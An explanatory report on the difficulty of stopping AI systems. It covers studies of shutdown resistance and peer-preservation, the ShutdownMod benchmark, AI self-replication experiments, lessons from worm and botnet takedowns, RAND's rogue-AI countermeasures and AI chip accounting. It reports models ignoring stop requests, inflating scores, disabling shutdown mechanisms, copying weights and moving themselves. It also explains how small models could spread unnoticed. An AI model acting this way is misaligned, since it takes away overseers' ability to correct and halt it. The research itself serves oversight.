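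In the online discussion of the results, one critic argued that the team had explained away the behavior that worried people. The critic said that a model that resists shutdown in order to finish its task is reasoning just as Omohundro predicted, and that an explicit instruction only outweighs that reasoning for now. Another participant replied that protecting one task under particular circumstances is different from a general tendency to stay on, and that the experiment gives no evidence of such a tendency. They agree about what the models did but disagree about whether training on longer tasks will make models resist shutdown more generally. These experiments cannot settle that, because each task lasted only minutes.

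### Models asked to shut down other models

Companies increasingly have one agent supervise another, so whether a model is switched off may also depend on its supervisor's report. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses tested what these supervisors do.

The researchers placed models in a fictional AI company. In some scenarios, the model had to grade another model's work. The researchers made sure that an honest score would be low, and the model had information that a low score would lead to the other's shutdown. In other scenarios, it had to clear or move files on a server that held the other model's weights. Nobody told it to protect the other model. Company documents or stored notes available to it described how well the two had worked together before.

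Every model in the study sometimes protected the other model by inflating its score, disabling its shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, called it unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. Models also protected uncooperative models, but less often.

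The models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with another model in the scenario, and in 1% of trials without one.

Song told Fortune that her team does not know why this happens. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns from human writing, or applying too broadly what they had learned about avoiding harm. The researchers also raised the possibility of something like solidarity among AIs.

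A replication makes solidarity among AIs a less likely explanation. *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five models and mostly found the same pattern, in which models protected friendlier colleagues more. The rates were less stable. Those for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published figures by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it ran that model again. The replicators then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models they tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI.

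That suggests a general reluctance to harm colleagues. However, in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) observed five models in seven settings and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more apparent concern for models of their own family than for others. They caution that behaviour that looks like concern may have another cause.

For a company that uses one agent to supervise another, the inflated score matters more than the motive behind it. Lenient human managers also inflate scores, and the remedy is similar. Somebody else should check the scores, and the decision to shut an agent down should not depend on the supervising agent's report alone. If models do favour others from their own family, that is another reason to choose the second model from a different developer.

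### Stop requests to the models of 2026

The earlier tests used a few invented situations, which models may learn to recognise. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tests shutdown in the middle of ordinary work. The researchers took recordings of agents doing programming tasks, cut each one short, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what a model did next. Some recordings came from two standard sets of test problems, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and others from real developers' sessions with an agent.

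The team tried six requests, including a plain order to stop and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. An agent should not obey just anyone who tells it to stop, so the software around it could check whether a request carried the authorised operator's signature. The team ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models.

With the check available, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. The team had earlier run a smaller set of tests without any check, and also hidden false stop requests in the files that agents read during their work. The results on Terminal-Bench differ greatly between models:

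| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Obeyed a false request hidden in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

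Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the shutdown requests it could not verify, but none of the ones it could verify, which is roughly how an employer would want a careful employee to act. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when told to, but an attacker could also stop it by leaving a note in a file. A good off switch therefore requires more than low resistance, because anyone who can halt a hospital's or a power company's agents at will can use that ability as a weapon.

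A signature check removes much of this conflict, but in the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the software had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said they wanted to finish or hand in their work first. When Kimi K3 was asked to stop because of its budget, it treated the request as a reason to work faster. On the two sets of test problems, most of the models that failed to stop carried on with the task without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

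Even at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 0.3% on Terminal-Bench, a stop request sent to 10,000 agents would leave about 30 still working.

### From staged tests to deployed agents

Researchers can use a staged test to prove that a model is capable of resisting shutdown, and to compare models or wordings under identical conditions, but the test is a poor guide to how often models resist in ordinary use. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 in which secret self-preservation fell to almost nothing once the researchers removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal. Business customers almost never use such language. Song says her scenarios did not contain it either, so it does not explain why models protect each other.

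Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In the early version of Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in a third of its failures raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so some of the apparent resistance may have been an attempt to solve it. It would be more dangerous if a model complied only because the situation looked like a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models judge how much their transcripts looked like tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for records of real use, while the standard test problems scored about 0.95 or higher. This is encouraging for the method, although the models under test may detect signs that the judges miss.

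The tests also begin only when the operator asks the model to stop, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. The tested models were pursuing goals that somebody had just given them, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training. A model also passed by answering that it would stop, which does not prove that a real agent's process would have ended.

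There is little evidence on how often models resist shutdown in real use. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, cites a British think tank's analysis of 180,000 transcripts, which found 698 cases (about 0.4%) of AI systems acting against users' intentions or behaving deceptively. That figure covers misconduct of every kind, and the analysis gives no separate rate for resistance to shutdown.

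Such behaviour can be hard to classify, as one unstaged case shows. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model working as a researcher's assistant had read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut it down. The model considered setting up an outside program to restart itself but decided against it. It then saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption, asked for a missing access key and, once it had the key, moved itself to the new system.

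A conscientious employee might have done something similar, and the researcher could have withheld the key. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider the behavior misaligned but said that a model that prepares for its own shutdown could make other incidents worse. Nobody had asked this model to stop, so a test like ShutdownMod would have recorded nothing.

Models' statements about being retired are weaker evidence than their behavior. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that newer models express much less aversion to retirement than older ones. Fiora Starlight, who wrote it on behalf of Anima Labs, a research group that objects to how companies retire models, suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developers. Training could also have made them more willing to stop, or only changed how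 they talk about stopping.

For now, the safest off switch is one that works without the model's cooperation and runs on systems the agents cannot control. A model's willingness to stop adds a second layer of protection, which is useful for an orderly halt and when an agent has gained access it should not have. This willingness becomes far more important if copies are running on machines the developer cannot reach.

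## Computer worms, botnets and the problem of stopping software that has spread

Security specialists have spent decades removing malicious programs from computers that they do not own and often cannot find. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an AI model has spread from computer to computer as these programs do, so this work is the best evidence of how hard it would be to stop one that had. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers, often without anyone opening a file. A botnet is a group of infected computers that an operator controls, and releasing a worm is one way to build one.

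### WannaCry, Conficker and Emotet

The WannaCry worm began to spread on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded payment to unlock them. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed the fix. Within days WannaCry had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

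Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a web address with a long, meaningless name, and it stopped if it got an answer. Nobody had registered the address, so no answer came. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the code that afternoon and registered it for about $11 to count the infected computers. New copies then got an answer and stopped. Hutchins guessed that whoever wrote the program had wanted it to detect a researcher's test environment, where any address may appear to answer.

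Hutchins seized only one web address and needed no help from police or foreign governments. The stop condition took effect in every copy that could connect to the address, and nobody had to know where the copies were. But it did not unlock files WannaCry had already encrypted or protect computers cut off from the internet. Hutchins and his colleagues also had to keep the address online while attackers flooded it with traffic. Altered versions without the stop condition appeared within days, and in August 2018 a variant halted production at factories owned by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Anyone running an open-weight model could remove a stop condition just as easily, because it would probably be in the software around the weights.

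Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, infected several million Windows computers. Each computer calculated a new list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for orders, so the operators had to register only one to regain control. Researchers worked out the calculation, so defenders could register the addresses first. In February 2009 Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that run the internet's naming system formed what became the Conficker Working Group to do this. The operators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 domain endings, most of them national, and the group had to persuade registries around the world to block the addresses.

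The Conficker Working Group denied the worm's operators most of the internet addresses that infected computers checked for orders, but it did not clean the computers. In April 2009 the operators still got an update to some of them, because the worm's new version let infected machines pass files directly to one another. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group's work began, and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. By then the operators had abandoned Conficker. Infected computers that wait for orders do little harm if no orders come, but an AI agent running on its own copy of the weights could keep acting without them.

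Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later sold other criminals access to the more than one million computers it had infected. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took over several hundred of its servers. Police then used Emotet's own update system to send infected computers a replacement that reported to police servers and deleted itself on 25 April. This cleaned machines whose owners may never have known about the infection, but police altered those machines without asking the owners.

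Emotet returned in November 2021 through TrickBot, a botnet that had survived Microsoft's attempt to disable it in 2020. The police had removed Emotet's servers and most of its copies, but some of the operators were free and still had the program's code and their criminal partners. The published file of an open-weight model would serve the same purpose as Emotet's code.

### How quickly the survivors can grow back

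Suppose that a program has 10,000 copies and a coordinated operation removes 99% of them. If every copy then makes one new copy a day, the total doubles daily. The remaining 100 copies become 6,400 after six days and 12,800 after seven, so the number of copies passes its original level within a week. The daily doubling is an illustrative assumption, and nobody knows what the rate would be for an AI model.

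| Share removed | Copies left | Days until there are 10,000 again |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10.0 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 13.3 |

Leaving a tenth as many survivors delays recovery by only 3.3 days. Slowing the growth helps much more. If the copies doubled weekly, the 100 survivors would need about 46 days to recover, which would give defenders time to find many of them.

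Defenders can also keep removing copies. If the copies double each day and defenders then remove 60% of them, the total falls by a fifth every day, and the 100 surviving copies are down to about one after three weeks. If defenders remove only 40% a day, the total grows by a fifth every day instead. When copies double daily, being able to remove more than half of them every day therefore matters more than whether the first operation removes 99% or 99.9%.

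The calculation also assumes that the program never runs out of computers to infect. The million remaining copies of Conficker did not grow back into several million, presumably because fewer and fewer computers still had the flaw it used. An AI model might find new flaws as people fixed the old ones, but it would still need computers powerful enough to run it.

### Whether AI models can copy themselves

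To spread on its own, a model would have to get a copy of some weights, gain access to suitable computers, start the copy there and keep it running. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these skills separately with a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

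AISI nevertheless thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require a model to complete several of them in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four in only 13% of attempts. The leading models were also better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages, installing a copy and keeping it running. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in practice, or that it would try to without being told.

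In May 2026 Palisade Research tested several of these stages together. It told agents to break into another computer on a closed test network and start a working copy of a model there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. A successful copy could then attack another computer without human help.

Opus and GPT-5.4 both installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of copying their own weights. Outside a test, the Qwen copies would keep running even if Anthropic or OpenAI cut off the model that started the process. Qwen models could also copy themselves. A version with 122 billion weights succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, while one with 27 billion succeeded in 33%, so a model's size is a poor guide to this ability.

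*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes the experiment as reportedly the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication by AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part, agrees that it was probably the first time a model had broken into a new server to copy itself there, but says ordinary malware has copied itself for decades. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes him comparing many of the test environments to "soft jelly". The test computers contained deliberate flaws, and the agents knew which machines to attack.

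Palisade also built a simulator to estimate how fast such copying could go. For Opus, it projected 13,000 copies in 12 hours, assuming an unlimited supply of equally vulnerable computers. Starting from one copy, the number would double about every 53 minutes. At that rate, the 100 survivors in the earlier example would be back to 10,000 in under six hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers regard the figure as an upper limit, not a realistic baseline.

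Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which weakens the objection that Palisade's targets were too easy. But this was not self-replication, because the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers.

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about models spreading by themselves. The return of the Emotet botnet supports their view, because people rebuilt it. A criminal gang could similarly keep an AI agent running by renting new machines whenever defenders shut down the old ones.

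### Why a large model is easier to find than a worm

WannaCry was smaller than four megabytes, about the size of a photograph. O'Reilly told The Guardian that an AI agent might have to send 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every computer it broke into, which he expects would get it detected. That is at least 25,000 times the size of WannaCry, and sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than two hours. The weights of the largest models are several times larger than 100 gigabytes.

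WannaCry could run on almost any unpatched Windows computer, including old ones in hospitals. Most of those computers could not run a frontier model, which needs specialised chips that use a lot of power. Companies that own such chips have a financial reason to notice unauthorised use, because they could otherwise sell that computing time to customers.

These obstacles are much smaller for small models. The 27-billion-weight Qwen model ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. An A100 draws up to about 400 watts, much less than an electric kettle, so nobody could find the model from its electricity use. A larger model can run across several weaker machines, but it becomes very slow if those machines exchange data over the internet for every word it produces.

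An agent or its human partners could also rent computing power. The agent would then look like one customer among thousands, at least until it did something suspicious, but the provider could stop everything it was running there by closing the account. Stolen machines are harder to deal with because there is no account to close and the owners may not notice that somebody else is using them. In January 2018 the security company Proofpoint described Smominru, a botnet that had infected more than 500,000 Windows computers through the same flaw as WannaCry and used them to mine cryptocurrency, which takes heavy computation. Many were servers, whose owners might have been expected to notice the extra work.

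The Smominru botnet used ordinary processors, which are far more common than AI chips, so there would be fewer machines where an AI model could run unnoticed. For now, the size and hardware requirements of the largest models probably protect people fairly well against their uncontrolled spread. There is less protection against small models, which are becoming more capable.

### Last-resort measures against a rogue AI

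Most research on loss of control concerns prevention, and Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little addresses what to do afterwards. He proposes a framework for containing an AI system that has escaped human control, neutralising the threat, and making infrastructure and institutions resilient enough to limit the harm. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the American research organisation RAND in November 2025, Vermeer (2025) assesses three drastic ways to contain such a system and neutralise the threat. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that it threatens people on a catastrophic scale. He considers only measures with worldwide reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

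The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At full strength, the fast part of the pulse could produce 500 volts in a piece of metal one centimetre long, enough to destroy some small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the pulse's field to a tenth, and many devices have some protection against sudden voltages. Nobody can know how much damage the pulse would do to real data centres without trying it.

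One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

They would also probably harm people more reliably than the AI. Power lines are long conductors, so they pick up far more energy than a computer inside a shielded building. A power cut might stop the AI, but it would also disable hospitals, communications and the computers people would need to fight whatever survived. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate.

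Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but no single switch exists. If all the largest networks simultaneously stopped announcing which addresses they can reach, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these networks are probably based outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might reverse the change. A very capable AI might also find other routes.

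The domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, is a more promising target. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of it. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But if the root servers were shut down, most names would still work for about a day because many other servers keep copies of the records. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the system exists mainly because people find numbers hard to remember.

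Governments could also disconnect the physical links. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. He considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful.

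Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise this without the internet. The Conficker group could not get the infected computers cleaned even though it had email.

Vermeer's third option is software that fights the AI. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the AI needs. Another would hunt for copies of the AI and delete them. The hunter might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. But the hunter might need so much freedom to win that it could itself escape human control. Designers could build in a way to stop the vermin afterwards, but the AI might discover it and use it to stop them early, much as Hutchins used WannaCry's stop condition.

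Something similar has been tried at least once, in August 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Its traffic clogged networks, and organisations had to remove Welchia as well. The Emotet clean-up went much better because police controlled the servers from which infected computers already took updates, so they did not have to break into anything or spread a new program. A rogue AI would be unlikely to leave such a channel open.

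Vermeer considers the software option more likely to work than the other two, though still highly speculative. Each of the three depends on several doubtful assumptions all being true. He suggests combining the options but warns that even this might fail. He concludes that governments should plan with other countries in advance and, above all, prevent such a crisis.

That conclusion covers only some ways of stopping an AI system that had spread. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better than a nuclear pulse whenever authorities know where the AI is running. He also leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, and physical attacks on power stations and computing centres, which he thinks would be hard to carry out worldwide.

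The omission matters a great deal because current frontier models depend on data centres, which a local measure can reach. Cutting the mains supply might not be enough, since data centres have batteries and generators, but the operator can switch those off too. Vermeer's worst case involves an AI that can keep running without people to maintain its machines, which no current system can do. For a system that still depends on people, an order to the right data centre is far more useful than a global shutdown, provided somebody can identify it and get its operator to cooperate.

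### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also rehearsed how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. They played the president's senior security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. A cyberattack had taken over vehicles, robots and parts of the power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible.

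The participants' advice depended mostly on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example near Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about who was responsible could turn an AI accident into a confrontation between nuclear powers.

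In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. Many thought it might by then be nearly impossible to respond effectively. Participants in every run said that a private channel to China to discuss rogue AI would help, and that the two governments should set it up before a crisis.

The exercise cannot show what real officials would do. RAND wrote the scenario, each run took about two hours, and the organisers told participants who was responsible. But the Hugging Face attack suggests that a week of uncertainty is realistic. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in, even though it had records of what they had done. If the agents had been running an open-weight model on stolen machines, no developer would have had such records.

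Whoever was to blame, the participants wanted to strengthen the defences of essential services and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures can begin while investigators are still looking for the culprit, which makes them more useful than any plan that depends on identifying the culprit quickly.

They would still require information and cooperation that the government lacked. Smith and colleagues report that participants in every run doubted whether the United States could coordinate a large shutdown of vulnerable machines. Participants did not know which machines were most at risk or how to disconnect them safely. Private companies own most of these systems, and many robots come from foreign manufacturers. Some participants wanted physical switches built into machines, since a compromised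 machine might ignore an order sent over a network, but others worried about security and civil rights if so many products had such a switch.

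## Nuclear material accounting and the control of AI chips

A government can shut down a data centre only if it knows the data centre exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has tracked uranium and plutonium in most countries for decades, and several proposals would have governments do the same for the specialised chips that train and run large AI models.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

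In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Under the plan that its delegate Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The United States would surrender its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union refused the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

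*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their explanations for the plan's failure include Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. In one of these works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The order of the steps would have encouraged that view, since the Soviet Union had to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had their bombs.

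The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was less ambitious. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check, and in return they got access to civilian nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers agreed to this only after each had become vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

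President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the explanation, because American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

A country under full safeguards declares all its nuclear material, and each plant measures what comes in and what goes out. IAEA inspectors then check the records against what they find. They weigh containers, take samples, seal vaults and leave cameras running between visits. From time to time the plant measures its whole stock and closes its books:

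material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should have 520 kg left. If it measures 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly off.

The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how large a loss of nuclear material matters. *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the agency's definition, which is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The agency also sets a time within which inspectors should detect such a loss.

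| Material | Significant quantity | Detect a loss within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Detection times should roughly match the time a country would need to turn nuclear material into bomb parts if it had secretly prepared everything else, according to the glossary text in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA estimates that time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal. A country could therefore finish the parts between monthly inspections.

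The material in large plants is also hard to measure precisely enough. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants have to rely on cameras, seals and frequent checks as well as the accounts.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty, and during the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found it in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, but the earlier inspectors accounted only for material that Iraq had declared, and they had no routine right to enter buildings where it had declared none.

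In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreement with the agency. They must then declare much more, including uranium mines and workshops that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and analyse the dust, which may reveal undeclared enrichment. The protocol was in force in 136 countries, according to an IAEA text from about 2020 published by the American Nuclear Society. If the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared activity in such a country, it can ease routine inspections there. According to Hiroshima for Peace, 69 countries were under these combined arrangements at the end of 2021.

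Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call the IAEA's inspections extraordinarily successful except in Iraq. But the inspections are much weaker in the countries that already have nuclear weapons. In the five weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI agreement would most need to cover the United States and China, and neither has opened its entire nuclear programme to the agency.

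The superpowers did accept inspections under separate arms control treaties. One treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

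### An inventory of AI chips

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They mainly want to keep the chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Their system would work as follows:

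1. A company that wants to sell advanced chips applies for a government licence, naming the chips, the buyer and any later transfers it intends. Companies with a good record might be exempt if they report every resale or move.
2. Officers visit data centres and compare the chips there with the declared inventory.
3. Between visits, cameras designed to reveal tampering show whether the chips are still in the building.
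4. Analysts search satellite images for undeclared data centres, and officers inspect any that they find.
5. When an owner reports that chips are broken or obsolete, officers verify their disposal so that the owner can't quietly resell them.
6. Software inside each chip checks its location and disables it in a forbidden country. The chip may also need regular permission to keep working, and may connect only to other chips on an approved list.

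Violators would face fines, prosecution or a ban on further purchases.

The first five steps resemble nuclear safeguards, and the fourth addresses the failure in Iraq. The sixth, checking a chip's location, has no nuclear equivalent because uranium can't transmit its location. The check measures how long a chip takes to respond to signals from computers at known places. Singapore and Beijing are about 4,500 km apart, so a signal needs at least 30 milliseconds for the round trip, even at the speed of light. A chip that responds to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can't be in Beijing.

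Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this method would locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, except near a border. A smuggler might also copy a chip's secret key to a device in Singapore that answers in the chip's place. The method therefore requires chips that nobody can open without destroying the key.

In some ways chips are easier to account for than plutonium. They have serial numbers, they don't leave residue in pipes, and missing a few of them would matter little. Inspectors would need to detect a hidden stock large enough to train a dangerous model, but the number of chips needed to do that changes over time.

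### Training thresholds and how they age

Some laws impose extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, but can test the model's abilities only afterwards.

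The disadvantage is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations today and efficiency improves 3-fold a year, it will need 1/27 as many operations after three years. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, it will need 1/216 as many. The table shows how many chips these amounts would require for a 90-day training run, assuming each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of this in practice.

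| Years from now | Needed if efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Needed if efficiency improves 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ operations, about 32,000 chips | 10²⁶ operations, about 32,000 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵, about 10,700 chips | 1.7 × 10²⁵, about 5,400 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵, about 3,600 chips | 2.8 × 10²⁴, about 900 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴, about 1,200 chips | 4.6 × 10²³, about 150 chips |

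Including cooling and other equipment, 32,000 such chips might draw 45 megawatts, and a site of that size is hard to hide from a satellite. The 1,200 chips would need less than 2 megawatts and fit in an ordinary industrial building. Hendrycks and colleagues' view that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres may therefore be true only of large ones.

Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, which is close to a threefold reduction each year. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months. Over three years, halving every 5 months would cut the requirement to about 1/150, while halving every 14 months would cut it only to about a sixth. Researchers also infer these rates from how well models predict text, and the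 computation needed for a dangerous skill may fall at a different rate.

A fixed threshold will still cover the largest training runs. These will probably still produce the most capable models, because leading developers benefit from the same improvements. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computation used for models and their performance on standard tests. But the threshold will increasingly miss developers who match earlier leading models with far fewer chips. A government could lower it every year, but would then have to regulate more and more ordinary work. The IAEA doesn't face this choice, because better engineering can't reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb to almost nothing.

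### Smuggled chips and licensed chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and smugglers soon found ways around the rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

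The extent of AI chip smuggling is still too uncertain for a chip inventory to do what nuclear accounting does. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Under the table's assumptions, that range runs from too few chips for a single training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days to enough for several such runs at once.

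US policy changed direction in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, by then an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The conditions that followed in January included a cap on the number of chips going to China at half the number sold to customers in the United States, compliance procedures for buyers, and testing by an independent laboratory (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

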